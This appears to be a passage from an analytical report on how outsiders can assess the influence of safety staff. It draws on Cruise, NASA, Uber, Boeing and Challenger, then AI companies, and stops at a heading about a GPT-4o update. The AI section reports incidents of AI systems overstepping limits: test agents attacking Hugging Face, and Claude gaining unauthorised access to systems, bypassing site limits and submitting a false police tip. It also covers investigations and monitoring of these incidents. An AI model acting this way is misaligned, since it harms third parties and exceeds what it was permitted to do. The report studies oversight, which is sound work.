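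Vogt and West concluded that the data did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles of driving. If such injuries occur randomly and independently, one injury in five million miles is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a long-run rate between one per 200 million miles and one per 900,000. Total mileage is also a poor measure of the risk from a fault that appears only after a collision.

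The data were therefore too limited to show whether Cruise should stop, so the decision depended on whether stopping or continuing had to be justified. Vogt and West wanted evidence that justified stopping. If Cruise's rule had been to stop after any serious injury until engineers understood the cause, the same data would not have justified continuing.

Three weeks later, the DMV became the first to use its authority to halt operations. Cruise then paused its driverless cars everywhere and recalled 950 driving systems. It told federal regulators it had developed a software update that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

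More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed any regulator, but some of the people responsible for the briefings had not. The chief legal officer said he went into the DMV meeting without knowing about it. A vice president of government affairs said she first noticed the car's second movement while showing the video to the mayor's adviser. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had formal authority over what to disclose but lacked the information to use it well.

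Matt Wood, the engineer who had reported the dragging at 3:45 a.m., attended all four briefings that day. His job was to play the video, which Cruise staff expected to "speak for itself". In three of the meetings his internet connection faltered, and nobody from Cruise described what the officials might have missed. In the fourth, with the city's transport, police and fire officials, the video played properly, and the officials noticed the movement and asked about it.

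Some entries must stay uncertain. The DMV's officials did not believe that Cruise had shown them the full video, while most of the Cruise staff present thought it had. An examination of Wood's computer didn't resolve the dispute. Quinn Emanuel also gives two times for the meeting with the mayor's adviser, 9:05 and 10:05 a.m. An outsider should enter both versions and check whether the difference affects the conclusion. The difference in times doesn't affect it here, because the 6:00 meeting came before both.

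### What the Cruise report leaves out

The facts in an investigation are often more reliable than its conclusions about motive. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. In September 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration announced that Cruise would pay $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully. That November, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. An outsider could have learned the central fact from the 2:37 p.m. entry in January, without accepting the firm's view on intent.

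In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith thought the law firm had also been too gentle about what Cruise told the press. On 3 October, Cruise was still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, hours after its leaders had learned otherwise. Smith concluded that Cruise had misled the public and that at some point this became intentional.

He also noticed that the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions and almost nothing about its dealings with Cruise. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise largely operated independently, which could explain why. But the law firm also wrote that Cruise finally included the dragging in its third federal accident report after GM urged it to. The firm did not identify anyone at GM or quote what they wrote. GM owned about 79% of Cruise's parent company, so it could presumably have insisted on other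 things too. The record therefore needs a blank row for what GM's executives knew and decided between 3 and 24 October.

An investigation's recommendations can help show what a company lacked. Quinn Emanuel advised Cruise to have a chief safety officer or senior engineer, together with a regulatory lawyer, approve every accident report. Safety staff would then approve reports, but none of the recommendations would let them ground the fleet. That is unsurprising, since the firm's clients had not asked about it.

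Luu cautions against using the report to single Cruise out, arguing that the conduct it condemns is normal in technology companies and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. If he is right, Cruise's silence towards reporters is weaker evidence than the report's tone suggests, at least for anyone comparing Cruise with other technology companies. He also suspected that the writers of four of the five news stories he had read about the report hadn't read it.

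### NASA and the Starliner test flight

In 2024 two astronauts flew to the International Space Station on the first crewed test of Starliner, a spacecraft that Boeing built for NASA. Its thrusters malfunctioned, and the astronauts waited until March 2025 to come home in a SpaceX capsule. NASA chartered an independent investigation team in February 2025, and the team finished in November, according to a NASA statement that NASA Watch (2026) reproduced. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, released the 311-page report on 19 February 2026 (Central Florida Public Media, 2026).

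NASA was the customer and had approved the flight, so it had commissioned an investigation of itself. The investigation covered technical, organisational and cultural causes, a much wider scope than at Cruise. The investigators found hardware failures, gaps in the testing meant to qualify the hardware for flight, and "leadership missteps". According to Michigan Public (2026), they described leadership as "overly risk-tolerant" and found that trust between NASA and Boeing had eroded. Isaacman saw leadership problems in both organisations.

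Findings are usually more credible when they embarrass whoever paid for them than when they flatter the payer. NASA's criticism of itself is somewhat more credible for this reason, although Isaacman had taken over only in December 2025 and was mostly criticising decisions made under his predecessors. NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that he acknowledged NASA had "approved variances and agreed to fly" Starliner. (A variance is permission to depart from a requirement.) According to CNN, he also said that the spacecraft should not have carried a crew when it did.

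These admissions show that NASA had the right to approve the flight, which is far more authority than Cruise's safety teams had, and that it did approve it. Isaacman attributed this partly to design compromises and inadequate testing at Boeing that NASA did not fully understand. If so, NASA was in much the same position as the head of safety in the earlier example, who signs off but rarely learns the facts.

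Phrases such as "overly risk-tolerant" leadership are less useful here because they describe an organisation rather than a decision. To complete the row, an outsider would search the report for the reviews at which NASA accepted each variance and note who attended, who objected and who signed.

Earlier investigations belong in the record too. Starliner had problems on both of its uncrewed flights, in 2019 and 2022, and both were investigated, so the later decision to fly astronauts came after two official warnings. The Space Review quotes Isaacman as saying that those investigations did not "take sufficient action on the actual root cause".

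### Investigations at AI companies

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of what the agents did. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

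OpenAI invited the team in and set the dates it would cover. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI added, about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, a benefit it valued at about $400,000.

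The team spent six days at OpenAI, talked in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done. It could request more data but could not retrieve any directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had initially planned for two days but invited the team back twice, first to answer questions about the data and then to supply a fuller set after the team pointed out gaps.

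OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated on the cover that, unless the text noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also disclosed that it worried the exercise might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this worry affected some of its drafting and editing choices, though it stands by its conclusions. A reader can credit METR for admitting this and still suspect that a public agency with legal powers would have written a blunter report.

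The bigger problem for an outsider who wants to know who decided is that none of the seven questions covers who at OpenAI approved the test, who first learned of the attack, or whether anyone wanted to stop the test earlier. The report describes the agents in detail, but an outsider would have to leave most of the rows about people blank. METR itself had proposed a broader kind of investigation in July. The Decoder reported that such an investigation would also examine whether training had caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, and that it could take weeks or months.

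Anthropic investigated a less serious set of events itself. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic chose the cases, judged their severity and decided how much to reveal. It left out the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also briefed the White House and notified each agency, so some outsiders could compare its account with their own records.

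When a company assesses its own incident, the people affected are often the best available check on that assessment. Anthropic judged that the impact had been minimal. But after Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

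*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in response to the incident. This is evidence that the company will accept some inconvenience after a minor incident. To judge the influence of its safety staff, an outsider would also need to know who proposed the cutoff and whether anyone resisted.

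Preparing records for outside investigators can improve a company's own search, even before the investigators read them. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it scanned about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While assembling records for METR in August, it discovered a set that the scan had missed and found a fourth case there. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

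### What outside assessors may see and publish

METR's visit to OpenAI was a single investigation after an incident, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since given outside assessors continuing access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced its arrangement on 15 October, and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November.

| | METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Embedded assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 |
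|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Six days on site, with data that OpenAI supplied | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope |
| Publication | METR published its own report | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes independently |
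| What the company can remove | Any non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Narrow categories of sensitive information | Confidential information |
| Delay | No general right in the stated terms | No veto over publication | OpenAI can request one |

METR's position at Anthropic looks the strongest of the three. Staff who can use internal tools may come across a disagreement that nobody thought to mention, whereas an assessor with an agreed scope may have to know what to ask for. The grounds for redaction also seem narrower at Anthropic. OpenAI's right to remove confidential information could cover nearly everything an assessor learns about a decision, because most of what happens inside an AI company is confidential, so how OpenAI uses the right will matter more than how it is worded.

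Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions of the six METR evaluators, but it can remove some of the evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The French technology site Clubic put the lack of a veto in its headline, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, wrote that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

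An outsider who can read a company's private report and publish findings can tell the public what the company's own statement leaves out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, though it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but readers would not have known from it how close the estimate was to two.

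Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, which is one reason OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 worried some observers. Even with access, assessors may not ask the right questions. An assessor hired for technical skill might spend months testing models without asking who can postpone a release.

### Failures and hindsight

Because investigations follow failures, they mainly show outsiders the decisions that turned out badly. Investigators who know the outcome may also find the warning signs more obvious than they were at the time.

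Time-stamped evidence resolves much of the hindsight problem. On 24 October, Vogt told the DMV's director that Cruise could see "with the benefit of hindsight" that it should have paid more attention to the car's second movement. But three weeks earlier, before the first federal briefing, a Cruise lawyer had called that movement the biggest issue, and her colleagues had prepared answers to questions about it. The criticism that they should have mentioned it at the briefing therefore relies only on what they knew that morning.

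The refusal to ground the fleet is harder to judge. At 12:40 p.m. the executives knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian, but they did not know that the DMV would suspend their permit, and a careful chief executive might have made the same choice. To limit hindsight, a reader can cover the later rows of the record and judge each decision using only the earlier ones. A reader can also judge how the company reached the decision instead of how it turned out. Even if the decision was right, it is reasonable to ask why two executives could settle it in a single meeting.

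Selection is a harder problem, because an accident report typically covers only a few conflicts around one event. Readers can't use it to work out the share of conflicts that leaders settled in favour of safety, which is what Zohar and Luria measured. Readers of the Quinn Emanuel report cannot tell whether Vogt had agreed to ground the fleet on five earlier occasions or had never been willing to consider it.

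Investigations of near misses reduce the problem a little. NASA investigated the decision to fly Starliner even though the crew came home unharmed. But somebody has to notice a near miss and think it worth investigating. Assessors with continuing access could avoid this by choosing ten past launches at random, including ones that went well, and recording who objected to each one and what happened next.

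## Checking where the safety officer reports

Employees are less likely to object to a launch if the person who wants it also sets their pay. Outsiders rarely see these objections, but they can sometimes find out the safety staff's reporting line, which is the chain of managers who control their tasks, budget, pay and careers.

Suppose the head of safety who would rather launch in June than on 1 March reports to the head of product, who has promised March. He can influence her in four ways:

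- **Tasks:** He can ask her to test some features and leave others alone.
- **Budget:** He decides how many testers she has, which affects her chance of learning the facts.
- **Pay and career:** He writes her performance review and can replace her.
- **Access:** The chief executive hears her warning only if he passes it on.

A safety officer's warnings are less likely to reach the top of a company when they must pass through more managers. If each manager independently passes on an unwelcome warning 80% of the time, a warning that goes through three managers reaches the top about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

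If the safety officer reports to the chief executive instead, the head of product loses all four kinds of influence and the chief executive gains them. But this change doesn't give her the right to make decisions, and she could still have only the right to be consulted.

Some organisation charts also show a "dotted line" from the safety officer to a second person, such as a director. This usually means she keeps that person informed. To find her real manager, an outsider should ask who sets her pay and who can dismiss her.

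### How aviation and car standards treat independence

Under US aviation rules, the person ultimately responsible for a company's safety must also have the power to pay for it. Airlines and aircraft makers must have a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. The eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (14 CFR Part 5) requires each company to identify an accountable executive. This person must have final authority over the operations that the company's certificate allows, control the money and staff those operations need, and keep ultimate responsibility for their safety.

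The accountable executive appoints managers to coordinate the system and report on how well it works. Every other manager answers for safety in their own area. The company must also identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk. AI companies' safety frameworks often leave out this kind of information. But Part 5 does not require the people who check for risks to be independent of the people who run operations.

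Part 5 applied only to airlines until 2024, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation. Existing aircraft makers have until 28 May 2027 to comply. The rules also require a code of ethics making clear that safety is the organisation's highest priority. Once every company must make that statement, it no longer helps outsiders tell careful companies from indifferent ones.

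Airlines must also have a separate safety official. The eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* lists a director of safety among five full-time posts, alongside the directors of operations and maintenance, the chief pilot and the chief inspector. An airline must describe the director's duties and authority in its manual and tell the FAA within 10 days if the post becomes vacant. The FAA can approve a different arrangement if the airline shows it would be just as safe.

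The regulation doesn't specify whom the director reports to, but the FAA's guidance to its inspectors, *14 CFR Part 121 and 135 Air Carrier Safety Departments* (1999), recommends that the director be separate from other departments and report directly to the chief executive "to the greatest extent possible". The director passes safety findings to senior operations managers, who are responsible for correcting the problems, so the director has good access to senior management but can't veto its decisions.

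The Flight Safety Foundation's *Consensus on Need for FAA Guidance* (2000) reported that some aviation leaders wanted each airline to shape the safety officer's post to its own needs, while others wanted a more specific definition.

The car industry has a more precise definition of independence. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) is the part of the ISO 26262 standard that covers safety management for electrical and electronic systems in cars. Reviews, audits and assessments of the safety work require different degrees of independence, depending partly on how dangerous a failure would be. The engineering site 42how summarises the four levels:

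| Level | Who should carry out the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The check is advisable, and a different person should do it if it takes place |
| I1 | A different person must do it |
| I2 | Someone from a different team, who does not have the same direct superior |
| I3 | Someone from a different department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product |

I3 is useful well beyond cars because it separates management, funding and release authority, which companies often lump together as "independence". A safety department can have its own manager but depend on the product team for money, or have its own money but no say in the release.

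*Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) compared ISO 26262 with DO-254, a standard for aircraft electronics, and found that ISO 26262 requires independence only for these confirmation checks, not for the ordinary work of verifying a design. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions in production vehicles, so a robotaxi that misjudges a pedestrian while all its parts are working as designed is largely outside its scope.

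### Uber's self-driving unit

On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself. The operator behind the wheel was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

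The group employed more than 1,000 people, including 254 vehicle operators in Tempe. It had no safety division, and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations had those duties as well as his own, and had no experience in safety management.

About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. One had watched the road while the other made notes on a laptop. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made the notes simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. The NTSB concluded that the change had also removed a safeguard. A second operator might have noticed the pedestrian or reminded the first to watch the road.

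The department that ran the cars was therefore also responsible for asking whether one operator was enough, and no one had the separate job of objecting. On the ISO scale, this arrangement would fail even I1. The investigators did not establish who made the decision or whether anyone objected, so both of those columns in a decision record would be blank.

Someone with that job would have had several problems to address. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, and dismissed nine of them. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Engineers had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during self-driving tests because its radar might interfere with Uber's. They had also designed Uber's own system not to brake if braking could only soften a crash, so the safety of the test depended heavily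 on one person paying attention.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, after an internal assessment and an outside review. By then it had made several changes:

- It created a separate safety department under a newly hired head with a long background in safety management.
- It moved the operational safety and training teams out of operations and into that department, independent of the development and testing teams.
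- It put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alerted supervisors when a driver looked away.
- It let any employee report a concern and request that testing be suspended.
- It limited tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, but the technical changes are easier to connect to the crash. In Uber's simulation, newer software detected the pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. A better reporting line might have led Uber to make such changes earlier, but investigators could not test that. Outsiders also did not see the whole plan carried out, because Uber expected to complete its safety management system by 2024 but agreed in December 2020 to sell the group.

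### NASA's safety staff and the Columbia accident

Unlike Uber's self-driving group, NASA had a large safety organisation when the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam from the shuttle's fuel tank had punctured its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that the safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for resources and could not do detailed analyses independently. Pressure over cost and schedule could therefore affect their judgment without anyone intending it.

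Safety staff could either accept the programme's analysis or argue against people who had more information. While Columbia was in orbit, safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam but did not challenge the conclusions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the programme controlled the budget that determined how likely its checkers were to learn the facts. The arrangement would have failed I3 on resources, even though the safety staff had their own departments.

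The board recommended two changes. NASA's safety office at headquarters should have direct authority over all the shuttle's safety staff, with its own resources. NASA should also create an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for the programme's cost or schedule. This authority would:

- set the technical requirements and be the only body that could waive them
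- decide which events counted as anomalies
- run the systems for analysing and reporting hazards
- verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch.

The power to classify anomalies could affect whether a shuttle flew. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the shuttle's boosters. Programme managers decided not to classify it as an in-flight anomaly, and flights continued before anyone had solved the problem. Under the board's proposal, people with no launch date to meet would have made that decision.

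The proposal therefore combined a new reporting line with authority over specific decisions. The programme would still have built and flown the shuttle, but it could no longer have waived safety requirements for itself. Outsiders can look for the same separation at a company by asking who grants exceptions to its safety rules and whether that person also has to meet a deadline.

NASA later adopted a modified version, with separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. It had these authorities when it approved the variances that allowed Starliner to carry astronauts in 2024. Independent authorities can still accept too much risk, especially if they don't fully understand a contractor's design.

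### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on behalf of the FAA, under an arrangement called an organization designation authorization. They must do this work independently of Boeing, but Boeing pays them.

Boeing reorganised after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. In 2021 it created the post of chief aerospace safety officer. The officer reports to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. Boeing also separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and business divisions.

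The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* is unusually good evidence about whether a new reporting line worked. Congress ordered the review in 2020, and the panel completed it in February 2024. Over about a year, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys that Boeing and two unions had conducted, and held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each. The interviewees ranged from production workers to a board member, and also included FAA staff. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

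The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them. Managers could still affect unit members' salaries and their ranking for furloughs (temporary layoffs). Some unit members said their managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. The supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career could also take part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

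Some engineers had new supervisors "on paper" but had barely met them and still reported to their old ones. Boeing's written procedures also still described the old structure. This fits the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, although it could also have been an unfinished reorganisation. An outsider who had seen only the new organisation chart would have thought the engineers were more independent than they were.

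Even a well-protected unit member could be overruled by people above her. FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers overruled both the unit members and the FAA's own oversight team by making agreements with Boeing without consulting them.

The panel also examined Speak Up, an internal reporting system that Boeing launched in 2019. Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers about safety problems, but the panel could not confirm that managers recorded and resolved these reports systematically. In some cases, the manager investigating a report could be in the same reporting line as the employee who made it, with authority over that employee's pay and discipline. Employees who used the formal system did not always learn what happened to their reports.

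The panel did not publish how many interviewees held each view, and confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's proprietary information out of the report. Boeing arranged the logistics of the interviews, and some employees said its lawyers had briefed them beforehand. This probably made employees more guarded, which would make their criticisms more credible but could also have hidden other problems.

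On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a plug covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The NTSB concluded in June 2025 that workers had removed four bolts to allow a repair and had not put them back. It blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory staff, and found that the FAA's ineffective oversight had contributed.

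Boeing had a chief aerospace safety officer throughout this period, but the officer's place on the organisation chart did not prevent a gap in the records of which parts workers had removed. A safety officer can act on a problem only if someone on the factory floor reports it or an inspection finds it, so the confusion about Boeing's reporting systems mattered as much as the officer's access to senior leadership.

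In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the FAA, a unit member found that a 737 MAX did not comply with the standards, and an employee from outside the unit pressed the member to sign it off anyway so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The panel's interviewees had described this kind of pressure in general terms.

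Later that month, the FAA nevertheless let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. In October it raised the limit on 737 MAX production from 38 to 42 a month. These decisions are evidence that the FAA thought production had improved, but not that unit members had become more independent. The NTSB had also criticised the FAA's oversight a few months earlier.

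### Cruise's chief safety officer

In November 2023, a month after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise (2023) said it would hire a chief safety officer who would report directly to the chief executive, Kyle Vogt. Louise Zhang, the vice president of safety and systems, would do the job in the meantime. The FAA had recommended the same reporting line for airlines.

The new post probably would not have changed the decision to keep the fleet operating, because Vogt had made that decision himself, with his chief operating officer. A chief safety officer could have turned the safety and engineering teams' question into a formal recommendation, which would have been harder to dismiss and easier for investigators to trace. But Vogt could still have rejected it, and he would have controlled the officer's pay and career.

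The officer would have needed either the authority to stop the fleet or a way to appeal to someone above Vogt, such as the board or General Motors, to change the outcome against Vogt's wishes. Cruise announced neither. The board did commission an independent assessment of the company's safety operations and culture, which gave the board information that didn't come through Vogt.

The week after it announced the post, Cruise put its legal and policy, communications and finance teams under Craig Glidden, a General Motors executive who sat on Cruise's board and was becoming its chief administrative officer. The departments responsible for what Cruise told the public and its regulators now had a manager with authority outside the company, while safety remained under Vogt. That makes sense if the directors thought Cruise's main failure was its lack of openness.

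A chief safety officer might have made more difference to the disclosures, because a senior official in touch with both the engineers and the people briefing regulators could have made sure that everyone at the briefings knew about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel later recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer help approve accident reports, which would also have given the post a formal say in a specific decision.

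Vogt resigned on 19 November 2023, less than two weeks after Cruise announced the post, so nobody saw how the arrangement would work under him. Cruise hired a permanent chief safety officer in February 2024, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

### Separate department or line managers

Some safety specialists think a separate department is the wrong solution. The managers directly responsible for building or operating the product control the staff, money and schedules that determine how safe it is. If a safety department takes over responsibility for safety, these managers may start to see it as someone else's problem. The department may also know too little about the product to challenge them.

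The FAA describes a safety management system as "a decision-maker's tool", unlike traditional safety programmes, which are separate from business decisions. The FAA's expert panel on Boeing quoted this description and found signs of that separation at the company. Employees thought the new system should run alongside older safety processes without disturbing them. Boeing had detailed procedures for using the system to evaluate product safety decisions, but none for working out which business decisions affected safety.

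The case for a separate safety department is that line managers have deadlines to meet, and a manager who decides whether his own schedule is safe has a conflict of interest, even if he is honest and competent. Columbia is the strongest example. NASA had plenty of engineers who understood the shuttle, but the programme that employed them and paid the safety checkers also had launches to complete. Uber is a more ambiguous example. Its head of operations had a conflict of interest, but he also lacked relevant experience, and a better-qualified line manager might have kept the second operator.

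The disagreement depends partly on why safety problems go uncorrected. If managers don't know about them, moving safety specialists closer to the work should help. If managers know but have reasons to carry on, the specialists need to be independent of them. Boeing had both kinds of failure within a few months. The missing bolts on the 737 MAX seem mostly to be a case of managers not knowing, while pressing a unit member to approve an aircraft that the member had found noncompliant is a case of managers knowing and carrying on.

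Most regulated industries therefore combine the two approaches. An airline's managers are accountable for safety in their own areas, and the airline must also have a director of safety. The Columbia board would have left the shuttle programme in charge of its work but taken away its power to waive requirements. Such combinations work only if each side has a clear role. Otherwise, line managers can assume the safety department has checked something while the department assumes they have.

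Most studies measuring the effects of a risk officer's standing have looked at banks, so the argument about technology companies relies heavily on individual cases. Those cases suggest that having a safety department is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger if the department has its own budget and line managers need its approval for exceptions.

### Reporting lines at AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all named people to lead parts of their safety work. But their safety frameworks give more detail about the powers of posts and committees than about how the people in them are managed.

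At OpenAI, the head of preparedness leads the work on severe risks from the company's models. OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. The company also has a Head of Safety Systems. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, so the chief executive can choose the group's members and also reject their recommendations.

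Anthropic made Jared Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. As a co-founder and chief science officer, he had far more influence than a typical compliance manager, but he also helped lead the research that made the models more capable. In aviation terms, he was closer to a line manager accountable for safety than to an independent director of safety, so the arrangement has the advantages and the conflict of interest described above.

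Google DeepMind relied more on committees. In April 2025 it described a Responsibility and Safety Council co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, led a separate council on the risks of more advanced AI. Senior members give a committee better access to the chief executive, but they may be responsible for the products it reviews.

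These appointments do not show who held every post in December 2026, or who set the holders' budgets and pay. An outsider should therefore record the reporting lines as unknown rather than assume that someone with a senior title reports directly to the chief executive.

The chief executive's role at OpenAI and Anthropic resembles that of an airline's accountable executive, with authority over both the money and the final decision. It isn't unusual by aviation standards for a chief executive to decide whether a product is safe enough. But an airline's accountable executive works under a certificate that the FAA can suspend or revoke, while the AI companies' frameworks are largely their own policies.

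Job advertisements sometimes name the manager for a post, and former employees may know who wrote their performance reviews. Outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, could probably find the reporting line in an afternoon. They could also ask who allocates computing power for safety tests, because an AI company's safety team may have enough people but too little computing power to check a model before launch.

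## Testing a claimed power to stop a launch or halt operations

Outsiders can learn more from a cancelled launch or a grounded fleet than from an organisation chart, because somebody gave something up to stop. But companies also stop for reasons unrelated to their safety staff's influence. A regulator may be about to act, computing power may be short, or the product may not work yet.

### Five tests for a stop

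| Test | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it? | Safety staff objected, and the people who wanted to go ahead gave way | The product team wanted more time as well |
| What did it cost? | Lost sales, a missed date or discarded work | Time the company would have lost anyway |
| Did outside pressure come first? | The company acted before outsiders knew of the problem | A scandal, lawsuit or official order came first |
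| Who could lift it? | Someone with no launch date to meet, on conditions set in advance | The executive who wanted the launch, at any time |
| What happened to the product? | The company fixed the fault and published evidence of the fix, or dropped the product | The same product came out later with little changed |

Each test checks whether a company indifferent to safety would have done the same thing. Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country in October 2023, but California had already suspended its permit, and almost any company might have paused at that point.

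A halt that ends on a fixed date is weaker evidence than one that ends when the product passes a test, because the company can resume on that date without having solved the problem.

### Who has to prove what

Launch decisions, like Cruise's decision to keep its fleet running, can depend on who has the burden of proof. Doubt delays a launch if its supporters must show that the product is safe, but not if objectors must show that it is dangerous.

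The best-known example is a teleconference on 27 January 1986, the evening before the space shuttle Challenger lifted off. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, were worried about the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, because cold made the rings stiff and hot gas might escape past them. The coldest launch so far had been at 53°F, and the engineers expected the rings to be at about 29°F the next morning. Thiokol recommended waiting until the rings reached at least 53°F.

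NASA's booster managers objected. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, as long as it stood by its recommendation.

Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, which lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch, although the engineers who had objected still opposed it. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

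Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission investigating the accident that it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. He said this was the reverse of a normal flight review. Lund testified that they had tried and failed to prove the boosters would not work.

The engineers' charts showed that gas had leaked past the rings in launches at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to explain the leaks. The commission's 1986 report added the launches without damage, which made the pattern much clearer. Rings were damaged in four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above and in every colder launch. Nobody had made that comparison on the night. If NASA had asked for proof of safety instead, the engineers would not have needed the comparison, because no shuttle had flown at anywhere near 29°F.

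In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had not knowingly gambled. She wrote that NASA's reviews routinely demanded numbers from anyone making a technical claim, and that years of accepting minor damage to the O-rings had made such damage seem normal. On her account, the burden of proof can shift to the objectors without anyone deciding that it should.

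An outsider can check what a company's rules require when nobody can prove whether there is a problem. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule that puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. If monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless the teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity".

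### The GPT-4o update

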